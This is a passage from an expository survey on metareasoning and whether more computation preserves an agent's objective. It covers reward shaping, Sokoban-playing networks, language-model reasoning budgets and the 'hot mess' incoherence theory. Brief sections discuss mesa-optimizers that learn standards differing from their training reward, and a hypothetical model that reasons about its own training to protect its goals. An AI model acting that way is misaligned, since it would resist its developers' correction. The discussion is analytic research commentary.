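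Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The second network finishes in time with probability ½, so running it alone scores 0.25. Doubling the machine's speed halves every running time and changes which program is best:

| Program | Score on the original machine | Score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| first network only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
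| second network only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| third network only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| all three in order | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The program that runs only the second network is among the best on the slow machine, and it scores higher on the fast one. But there it scores well below the program that runs only the third network, which did worse on the slow machine. The right-hand scores also apply to the original machine if the deadline can fall anywhere in the first 20 seconds. Giving an old program more time is therefore different from using the program that is best for the longer time.

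When the deadline is uncertain, the best program often runs a quick network first, so that it has an answer if time runs out, and then a slower one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with forty networks to choose from. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

The finished program is just a list of networks and an instruction to use the latest answer, but the post office's values have shaped it. The designer leaves out any network whose expected utility is lower than that of rejecting the letter. If the post office came to mind rejections less, the designer would remove the weaker networks, even though the machine doesn't store the utility of a rejection.

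The parts of a system built for one purpose do not all have to pursue that purpose. Livnat and Pippenger (2006) argue in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that conflict can emerge inside such a system, even when natural selection acts only on the whole.

### When a faster machine makes up for a worse program

The exact best program may change with every small change in the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. In the version that uses average scores, a program l has this property if there is some number k for which

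V(l, kM) ≥ V(l′, M) for every program l′

where kM is the same machine made k times faster. Another version compares the programs' worst scores, and only in environments above a certain complexity. In both, a program is "basically along the right lines" if its only shortcoming is one that faster hardware would cure.

A single program can have this property for many kinds of deadline at once. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4 and 8, and so on, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three networks above, it runs the first network twice and then the third. On the original machine the third network would finish after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline of 10 seconds or less. On a machine four times as fast it finishes after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment the program has an answer at least as good as the best program would have on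 the original machine.

This guarantee compares a program on a fast machine with other programs on a slow one, so it does not rule out a better program for the fast machine, as the table shows. Even the program for many deadlines needs an outside stopping rule, either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a threshold for an acceptable answer. It therefore needs at least this much information about the scorer's utility.

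Russell and Subramanian say they speed up the machine instead of letting the program run k times longer because the programs they have in mind control their own running time and trade it off against the quality of the answer. A program that stops after the second network would not use the extra time, and one forced to continue would in effect be a different program.

### Giving a limited planner a different goal

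The mail sorter has no goal of its own to compare with the post office's, but the agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) do. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, and designers usually set that reward to measure what they want. Sorg and colleagues instead had the designer judge the agent by one reward and choose another, the *internal reward*, for the agent to maximize. They conjectured that an agent without limits gains nothing from a different internal reward, and that a limited agent often does.

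In their first experiment, a simulated bird hunts for worms on a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One worm at a time appears at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, the next appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm. The bird learns what its actions do, and at each step it computes which action brings the most reward within the next d steps. From some positions it has to look 8 steps ahead to find the worm. A bird with a smaller d sometimes finds that every plan is worth 0, and then it moves at random.

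Sorg and colleagues added an internal reward for doing something the bird had not done lately. The full formula was

internal reward = β_E · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. For each lookahead from 0 to 9 they searched for the weights β_E and β_c that led to the most worms. At 0 the bird doesn't plan and the weights made no difference. At 8 and above, the designer's own reward was already best. In between, the added reward helped greatly, and in some cases a bird that had it did as well as one that looked two steps further ahead without it.

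Three more experiments removed the limit on lookahead and limited the agent in other ways. In one, the bird could perceive the worm only when both were on the same square. In another, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model of the world could not represent this. The table gives the worms eaten per step.

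| Limit | With the designer's reward | With the best internal reward | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| cannot see distant worms | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| cannot tell two dark squares apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| cannot model the fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The benchmark in the first row is an agent that remembers where it has already looked. In the other rows, the benchmark is the best agent that goes around the difficult squares.

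With the designer's reward, the short-sighted bird ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, compared with about 1,200 if it had moved at random. With the best internal reward, which gave nearly seven times as much weight to novelty as to eating, it ate about 14,900. In the dark room, the bird with the designer's reward kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best internal reward penalized squares where the model made large errors, so the bird took the long way round. All these birds planned to unlimited depth, so more lookahead could not have helped them.

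The authors built these small worlds to expose particular limits, and they found the internal rewards by trying many candidates in the same worlds. Both choices favour their claim. Their fifth experiment, however, used a standard task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding height helped at every setting except the coarsest. Finding a good internal reward still takes a lot of computation. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) proposed a way to adjust it during the agent's lifetime. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) continued that line of work and still described computing the best one as a big challenge.

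The same design problem may arise in evolution. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treat evolution as the designer and ask which internal rewards would lead to evolutionary success. On this account, an animal could be curious because curiosity helped its ancestors reproduce, without having reproduction as a goal.

### Why shorter planning can win

A designer can also make a planner's standard differ from the one used to score it by changing how heavily the planner weights future rewards. Reinforcement learning usually represents this weighting with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, and a γ of 0.5 to about 2. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) scored agents with one discount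 factor and had them plan with a smaller one.

They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and scored every plan with γ = 0.99. The planner had to estimate the rules of its world from 5 to 50 short sequences of experience. It then computed the best plan as if that estimate were exact. On average it did best when planning with a γ between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps. Planning further ahead led to worse results, even though the extra computation carried no penalty. The best horizon was longer when the planner had more data.

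Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, the error of fitting a rule to accidents in the data. With γ = 0 and known rewards, the planner takes whatever pays most immediately, and errors in its picture of the world cannot affect the choice. As γ grows, more plans could turn out best, depending on how the world works. For ten states and two actions they eventually number at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner looks good only because of an error in the estimate. If the planner has n observations of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

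R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

Here γ_eval is the scorer's discount factor, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of plans that could be best at the planner's γ. The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, which disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The second term comes from errors in the planner's estimate of the world. It grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the bound is usually lowest at an intermediate γ.

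The same pattern appeared when the planner had accurate rules but the problem was too large to solve exactly. Jiang and colleagues gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision and varied how far ahead each one ran. An intermediate depth was best in all three cases, and the best depth rose with the number of simulations. "More thinking" can therefore mean more simulations or longer ones, and making them longer without adding more eventually worsened the planner's performance.

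These results are consistent with the proof that thinking cannot lower the expected value of a choice when it uses no time or other resources. The proof assumes the reflection condition, and a planner that treats a rough estimate as exact gains unjustified confidence by planning further ahead. An ideal agent would consider every world consistent with its data. If the model is accurate, the usual trade-off returns, and *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studies how much a planner then loses by using a shorter horizon. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a planner that looks less far ahead in the parts of its world where its learned model is worse.

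A designer could set a planner's γ to 0.5 for the sake of rewards a hundred steps away, but someone who read the program might conclude that the planner had an impatient goal.

### A planner that outgrows its reward

Sorg and colleagues searched for a new internal reward at every depth of lookahead, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a planner keeps a reward chosen for a shallow search and then searches deeper.

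An agent starts five steps from food in a long corridor and can step towards it or away from it. Eating the food gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the designer cares about nothing else. At each step the agent plans a fixed number of moves ahead, makes the first move of the plan with the highest total reward, and plans again. It breaks ties by choosing the plan that gets its reward sooner, or at random if that is also equal. An agent that plans only two moves ahead cannot detect the food from the start, so the designer adds an internal reward of 0.3 for each step towards it. The agent now walks straight to the food and eats it.

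The designer then installs a faster computer, and the planner looks 20 steps ahead. When it is one step from the food, entering would yield 1.3, which is 0.3 for the step plus 1 for the food. But the planner could also step back and forward nine times before entering, which would take 19 moves and yield 9 × 0.3 + 1.3 = 4.0. So it steps back. After the next move it is one step from the food again, still looking 20 steps ahead, and it makes the same calculation. It keeps pacing back and forth and never eats, although every plan it makes ends with eating.

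| Steps of lookahead | Value of entering now | Value of the best plan that delays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 | eats |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | eats |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | never eats |
| 20 | 1.3 | 4.0 | never eats |

The problem starts at a depth of 3 steps, just deeper than the designer tested the reward. A smaller bonus would not fix this, because any positive bonus makes another lap worthwhile.

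The internal reward never changed, and the deeper planner collects more of it. It collects 15.6 in its first 100 steps, while an agent that eats collects 2.5 in total. A defender of goal invariance can therefore say that the agent's goal stayed the same and that extra thinking helped the agent pursue it. But the designer wanted the agent to get the food, and the agent failed to do so when it thought longer.

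The usual reply is that the designer chose a bad bonus. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to choose a safe one, with a method called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′. In the corridor, where γ is 1, this adds 0.3 for each step towards the food and subtracts 0.3 for each step away, so a lap back and forth now earns nothing. Entering at once and entering after nine laps both total 1.3, so the planner, which prefers earlier reward, eats at every depth of lookahead. Ng and colleagues proved that, in any environment, a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged for an agent that plans without a depth limit.

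This answers the corridor example, but the same guarantee makes shaping useless to some of the agents that need help. Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted bird already planned without a depth limit, but its model of the world was mistaken. The theorem also applies to that model, so a potential defined on what the bird could perceive would not change its choices, and it would still eat about two worms in 200,000 steps. It ate more only when its internal reward made a different plan best. When the bird could see the whole grid and look 8 steps ahead, no internal reward did better than the designer's own.

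## The view that trained agents pursue the same objective better with more thinking

Unlike the agent that paced in front of its food, which had a bad bonus in its program, a trained agent has no reward written into it. On one view, it still pursues whatever its training scores measured, as well as it can in the time it has. A network that must act after a few rounds of calculation can only approximate the best action. More rounds would improve the approximation without changing the objective.

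Let a* be the best action available and a_t the action the agent would take after t steps of thinking. The loss from acting at that point is

U(a*) − U(a_t)

On this view, training has fixed U, and the loss shrinks with t because a_t gets closer to a*. Hay and colleagues could build a fixed U into their model. For a trained agent, a fixed U is a conjecture, and testing it requires a task where researchers know exactly what training rewarded.

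### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues used the game to study the DRC, a kind of neural network they had designed. They gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure, but it behaved as if it planned ahead, and it solved more puzzles when given extra computing time.

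In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy on 900,000 puzzles. The network has three layers, and each keeps a grid of numbers in memory that lines up with the squares of the board. To choose a move, the network reads the board and runs the three layers three times. Its memory carries over to the next move. In training, it earned 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

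To make the network think for longer, the researchers show it the opening board several times in a row and ignore the moves it outputs. This changes the network's memory but not the puzzle. The network gets no new information about the board and loses no points, so these steps fit the theory's definition of a computation almost perfectly.

The network solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty puzzles without extra thinking steps. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate dropped slightly beyond 16. Extra thinking that carried no penalty would never lower an ideal agent's expected score. This network learned to think on boards that usually changed after every move, so its success rate may have dropped because a board that stays the same for many steps is outside what it learned to handle.

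The six extra steps helped most on puzzles with longer solutions. On the puzzles that the network solved only with those steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early when it ran without them. Such a push earns 1 point immediately but can put the 10 points for finishing out of reach. A network whose goal was always the 10 points would make this mistake if it moved before it had a complete plan, even though the mistake makes it look as if it valued quick points more.

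More thinking time does not fix some failures. Taufeeque and colleagues built puzzles in which a long corridor zigzags across the board. The network, with a modified output stage that lets it handle larger boards, solved these up to a size of 15 × 15 but failed on every larger one, however long it thought. The group later found that the signal carrying the plan faded as the plan grew longer. When they multiplied some of the network's weights by 1.2, it solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. The original network had the right kind of method, but some of its connections were too weak, which more thinking steps could not change.

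### Paying for time to think

The network also takes extra time to think without being made to. It cannot pass a turn, but near the start of a puzzle it sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box. Each wasted move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops on their medium puzzles and asked whether they were mistakes.

Several results suggest that the network used most of its loops to gain thinking time. Forcing it to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network made the same moves as it had after the loop for 30 or more steps in at least 60% of cases. Its plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and during loops they improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing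 still replaced many of their loops with standing still.

The pacing resembles metareasoning. A loop of six moves loses 0.6 points, so, ignoring the smaller rewards, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of earning the final 10 points by at least six percentage points. A network that paced before every puzzle would lose points needlessly on the easy ones, but this one tends to pace when its plan is poor. It was never taught a rule for stopping, and learned both when to think and where to push the boxes from the same score.

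### Reading the plan inside the network

A higher success rate does not show what the network does with its extra time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC's internal activity with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from that activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

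Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Over these passes, the decoded plan increasingly matched the network's later moves. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network first planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

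A probe might pick up a pattern that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers built 200 puzzles where the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more where the player could push a box along a short or a long route. They then altered the network's internal activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The player took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81%. Alterations of similar size taken from untrained probes worked at most about a third of the time. The decoded plan therefore guides the moves, and the network improves that plan while it thinks.

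Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) later found similar behaviour in a different design. In *Looped Actor*, they trained a network that applies the same block of calculations up to 16 times before each move and keeps no memory between moves. The network stops when another pass barely changes the probabilities it assigns to its possible moves. In the puzzles it solved, it used about 6 passes when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In the puzzles it failed, the number of passes had no clear relation to difficulty.

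Between the first pass and the sixteenth, the accuracy of probes predicting the next push of an optimal solution rose from 50% to 75%. Accuracy rose from 30% to 45% for the fourth push ahead, and only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push ahead. The network forms a rough plan for the whole solution almost immediately, and the remaining passes mostly refine the next few pushes.

Running longer can also make up for a network's smaller size. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The two-layer network started with less complete plans and caught up over the next few moves. Adding layers and running longer both seem to improve the same approximation, although the smaller network was also receiving new board states as it caught up.

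### A known reward and an unexpected standard

These results favour the view, but they concern plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also looked for a number inside the network that measured how good each plan was, and found none. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues returned to the question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) by working out from the weights how the network builds a plan.

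Specific positions in the agent's memory become active when a box should move in a given direction from a given square. With each pass, the weights extend trails of this activity from the boxes and from the targets until the trails meet. When a trail hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the dead end. When two trails compete for the same box, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives, so a trail's strength works somewhat like an estimate of its value.

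The researchers found that longer trails were no weaker than shorter ones, even though every move costs 0.1 points. The network usually picks short routes because trails grow only a little with each pass, so a short one tends to connect first and suppress the others. To test this, the researchers chose a puzzle in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the network kept the shorter one.

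The long route scored roughly 0.6 points lower under the training reward. More thinking would probably not have corrected the choice, because the winning trail erases the other. The network seems to follow a standard like "use the first complete plan", which agrees with the training reward as long as plans start from nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning. Taufeeque's team considers the mismatch benign, which it is in Sokoban, and had to tamper with the network's memory to expose it. But even though they knew the exact training reward, they could not tell from it what standard the network had learned.

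This weakens the view without refuting it. In ordinary puzzles, extra thinking raises the score that training used. But the experiments cannot test whether thinking might make the network pursue something else, because Sokoban has nothing else to pursue. Suppose training had also taught the network to prefer having boxes against a wall. To detect this, a researcher would need to run the network with and without thinking steps on puzzles where that preference conflicted with finishing. In the standard puzzles, a network with this preference could solve more levels with more time and look just like one without it.

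### Wrong values and poor maximizing in language models

Developers train language models on many scores at once, including people's preferences, rules about safety and the correctness of answers. No one can write down the resulting objective as they can for Sokoban. Qian and He (*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, 2026) nevertheless try to separate two ways a model can fall short. Its values may be wrong, or it may make an error of approximation by failing to find the answer its values favour.

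Qian and He measure the second kind with a quantity they call *rational value risk*:

risk = E[U(o°)] − E[U(o)]

Here o is the outcome when a judge evaluates the model's answer, o° is the outcome for a perfectly rational answer, and U gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The rational answer comes from the weights that would score highest on average. A model that reasons flawlessly from what it knows but lacks a fact it needs therefore counts as irrational, whereas in the theory of metareasoning even an ideal agent starts out ignorant.

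They tested models with 7 to 72 billion weights from the Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Tülu-3 families, along with newer systems such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. The tasks were mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH and MathArena), programming problems (HumanEval) and open-ended requests (UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval). For mathematics and programming, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the rational answer is always correct, so the risk is the model's error rate.

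Qian and He gave three of the smaller models reasoning budgets from 0 to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the risk at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Model and task | No reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.876 | 0.196 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.738 | 0.088 |
| Tülu-3-8B, MATH | 0.844 | 0.311 |

Most of the improvement came early. On GSM8K, the first 256 tokens cut Tülu's risk by 0.706 and the next 1,792 by only 0.029, so an early token lowered risk about 170 times as much, on average, as a late one. Qwen's risk rose slightly, from 0.738 to 0.764, before it fell. On MathArena's competition problems, the risk stayed high for all three models at every length. Taking the most common answer from many attempts also lowered the risk.

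An improving approximation would produce a steep gain that levels off. But this pattern doesn't show that the models wanted correct answers at every reasoning length, because the error rate counts every wrong answer as a failure to maximize. A model that cared about sounding confident, and happened to be right more often after more reasoning, would produce the same curve. Qian and He define wrong values and poor maximizing separately, but they measure only a total that may include both.

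The open-ended requests come closer to distinguishing them. In one version of the test, an outside model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each answer with a reference answer. In the other, the tested model made the comparison itself. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the supposedly rational answers in both versions.

| Model | UltraFeedback, outside judge | UltraFeedback, own judge | AlpacaEval, outside judge | AlpacaEval, own judge |
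|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.119 | 0.402 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.208 | 0.034 | 0.361 | 0.133 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.166 | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.122 | 0.069 | 0.079 | −0.002 |

A model's own judgement seems the better measure of whether it maximizes the values it holds, and by that measure it loses much less. Some of what the outside judge counts as irrationality may therefore be a difference in values. Qian and He offer another explanation, that models are biased towards their own answers. The outside judge may also be biased, since it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the rational answers.

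A similar doubt affects the finding that alignment training reduces irrationality. On UltraFeedback, with the outside judge, Tülu's risk fell from 0.675 after its first stage of training to 0.219 after a second stage that used people's preferences. The fall could mean that Tülu became better at pursuing its values or that its values moved closer to the judge's, since preference training is supposed to change what a model values. Varying only the reasoning budget at least keeps the model's weights fixed.

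### Training a model to stop thinking

If longer reasoning serves the same objective with shrinking returns, a model should learn to stop when the returns no longer cover the cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built a training method on this idea. Let x be a question, y its correct answer and z a piece of reasoning. The reward for the reasoning is

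reward = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − c · length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model answers correctly. The last term subtracts c for each token. Suppose that without reasoning the model would answer correctly with probability 0.2, and that c is 0.01. If 50 tokens of reasoning raise this probability to 0.8, the reward is 1.39 − 0.5 = 0.89. If 200 tokens raise it to 0.9, the reward is 1.50 − 2 = −0.50, so the method gives the shorter reasoning a higher reward even though it leaves the model less accurate.

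In each round, the model writes four pieces of reasoning for every question. The training software computes the reward for each piece, subtracts the average reward for that question, and discards the pieces that scored below average. The researchers then train the original model on the rest. They repeat this process five times.

The aim is a model that reasons only when the value of computation is positive, but the filter keeps any reasoning whose reward is above average, even if that reward is negative. Suppose the model already gives the correct answer with probability 0.95. Even perfect reasoning could gain only 0.05, so with c at 0.01 per token, anything longer than 5 tokens has a negative reward. If all four pieces of reasoning are longer than that, the software still keeps the ones that beat the average. The model therefore learns to reason more briefly than usual, but not that it should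 have answered at once.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning without penalizing length. They averaged the scores over four sets of questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4 | 222.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, value of computation | 50.1 | 170.8 |
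| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9 | 215.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, value of computation | 63.5 | 146.2 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. It used 35% and 42% fewer than the same models given only a few worked examples in the prompt. Its gains in accuracy over STaR are within the margin of error. On MMLU-CF, a broad test not used in training, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens than with STaR but scored 36.4, compared with STaR's 40.2, so some of the reasoning it had learned to leave out may have been useful.

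A model that had learned to value computation should also save more tokens on easy questions than on hard ones. The smaller model used half as many tokens on questions it could answer without reasoning as on the others, compared with about a third fewer with STaR. The larger model used 36% fewer tokens on easy questions with either method. It had learned to think less overall, but was no better than with STaR at telling when thinking would help.

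### Whether stopping and answering serve one objective

The theory requires an agent to use the same utility to decide when to stop thinking and to make its final choice. Of the trained systems here, the Sokoban network comes closest to meeting this requirement. Pacing and finishing both affect the same score, so training pushes the network to pace exactly when pacing gains more points than it loses.

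The network that Rusch and colleagues built stops thinking once its choice has settled, as measured against a threshold they set in advance. This rule does not depend on what is at stake. The network therefore keeps thinking if it wavers between two equally good moves, although an ideal agent would pick either, and it stops if it settles quickly on a bad move. The rule still works well in practice. The network matched a version that always used all 16 passes, while stopping early in more than 95% of cases.

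In De Sabbata and colleagues' method, one formula determines both the answer and when to stop thinking, but it doesn't quite match the user's objective. The formula rewards the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, so raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1. A user who only wants the correct answer gains 0.09 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The penalty per token is also the same for every question in training, whereas an ideal agent would think longer about questions that mattered more. A model trained this way learns a single penalty for thinking and may keep applying it even when a user would happily wait an hour.

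When a model stops reasoning can depend on a learned preference for brevity as well as its assessment of the question. If a larger reasoning budget overrides that preference, the model's answers may change because this second goal no longer influences them, while its standard for a good answer stays the same.

### If a model reasoned about its own training

None of these experiments shows a model trying to keep its objective, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected an advanced agent to do. Suppose a language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would affect later models, and chose those actions to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could just as well preserve bad goals.

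Reasoning of this kind would look like thinking for a goal that extends beyond the current task. If a model did it reliably, goal invariance would no longer depend only on what training happened to produce, because the model itself would be working to maintain its goals. An agent with one stable utility function would have a reason to protect it in every training episode that put it at risk, so a model that reasoned this way only occasionally would give little evidence of having one. The goals such a model protected would also depend on what it inferred its developers wanted, which could differ from one attempt to the next.

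## The view that trained agents have no single objective to keep

If what a model pursues can differ between attempts, longer thinking may have no fixed objective to preserve. On this view, training gives a network many tendencies that usually produce good answers, but nothing in the network corresponds to U_i, the utility that an action would turn out to have. Goal invariance would then be neither true nor false of the network, because it is about a quantity the network lacks.

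### Why an optimizer is a special case

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for this view in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They start by noting that a language model is a *dynamical system*, a rule that turns each state into the next. The state includes the text so far, so each new token changes it. An optimizer of a fixed loss is an unusual dynamical system because its steps keep leading towards lower values of the same quantity. Most dynamical systems drift, circle or settle somewhere that doesn't minimize any particular quantity. Optimizers have measure zero among dynamical systems, which means that a rule picked at random has zero probability of being one.

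Nobody picks language models at random, though. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM (2026) endorses a reply, written by the model Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training produces them. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors answered that this is the point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to train in. That answer is fair, but it leaves the measure-zero argument much weaker than it first sounds. The argument shows that a network has to be trained to become an optimizer, but gives no reason to think that such training fails.

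However, training only scores outputs at the lengths the model produces during training, so it puts little direct pressure on behaviour in much longer attempts. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with limits of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and found that they developed different patterns of reasoning. The same problem may explain why the Sokoban network solved slightly fewer puzzles after too many extra thinking steps.

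Randomness is the other difficulty. A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, and an early pick affects everything after it. Suppose each step shifts an answer by 1 in a random direction. The average squared deviation is 10 after 10 steps and 1,000 after 1,000 steps. If the system removes a tenth of its current deviation before each step, this average never rises above about 5.3. Hägele and colleagues argue that variance typically builds up like this unless something corrects it, and that correction is often impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

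Random errors can accumulate without making failures look aimless. Suppose each uncorrected step also contains a steady error of 0.1 in one direction. The steady error moves the answer by 1 after 10 steps and by 100 after 1,000, which are 1 and 10,000 when squared. The variance from the random errors is ten times larger than the squared steady error after 10 steps and ten times smaller after 1,000, so the longer path looks more like the pursuit of a wrong target. Only measurement can show which part grows faster in real models.

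### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later became one of the paper's authors, had tried to settle a related question by asking people. A common fear about advanced AI is that it will pursue a slightly wrong goal with superhuman skill. In his essay, he objected that this fear assumes smarter systems pursue goals more consistently, whereas people, apparently the smartest animals, have conflicting goals that change over time. He proposed that agents tend to act less coherently as they become smarter, which he called the *hot mess theory of intelligence*.

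Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence. Six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well one fixed utility function, or a consistent set of goals, would explain the entity's behaviour. Nobody ranked both, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this held among living creatures, organizations and AI models.

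Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and listed several reasons for doubt. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have ranked whatever they didn't understand as less coherent. For example, a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but have reasons that are harder to see. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the question also conflated different things. Someone with a dozen unrelated projects is poorly described by a single utility function, but need not undermine any of the projects. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a 2023 reply, found the essay reasonable but its arguments too weak to support its conclusions.

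Even if the hot mess theory is correct, smarter systems would not be less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an entity can achieve is roughly its total capability times the share of it directed at the same goal. An entity with a capability of 10 and a share of 0.9 achieves 9, while one with a capability of 100 and a share of 0.5 achieves 50.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

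error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. In statistics, variance usually comes from retraining the model, but here the weights stay the same and only the sampling and some of the prompts vary. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

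Take a question with four options, of which A is correct, and record each attempt as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. The error of an attempt is the squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0). Four models might produce these results:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C and D ten times each | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |
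| A and B fifteen times each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A fifteen times; B, C and D five times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

The last two models are right equally often, but the fourth model's mistakes are more scattered. For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version based on log probabilities, and reports that the squared version shows the same patterns.

The tasks needed correct answers because bias is measured as the distance from the correct answer. Hägele and colleagues used graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result. They also used questions from Model-Written Evals on topics such as self-preservation, where the correct answer is the one labelled as safe. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family,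 all from 2025.

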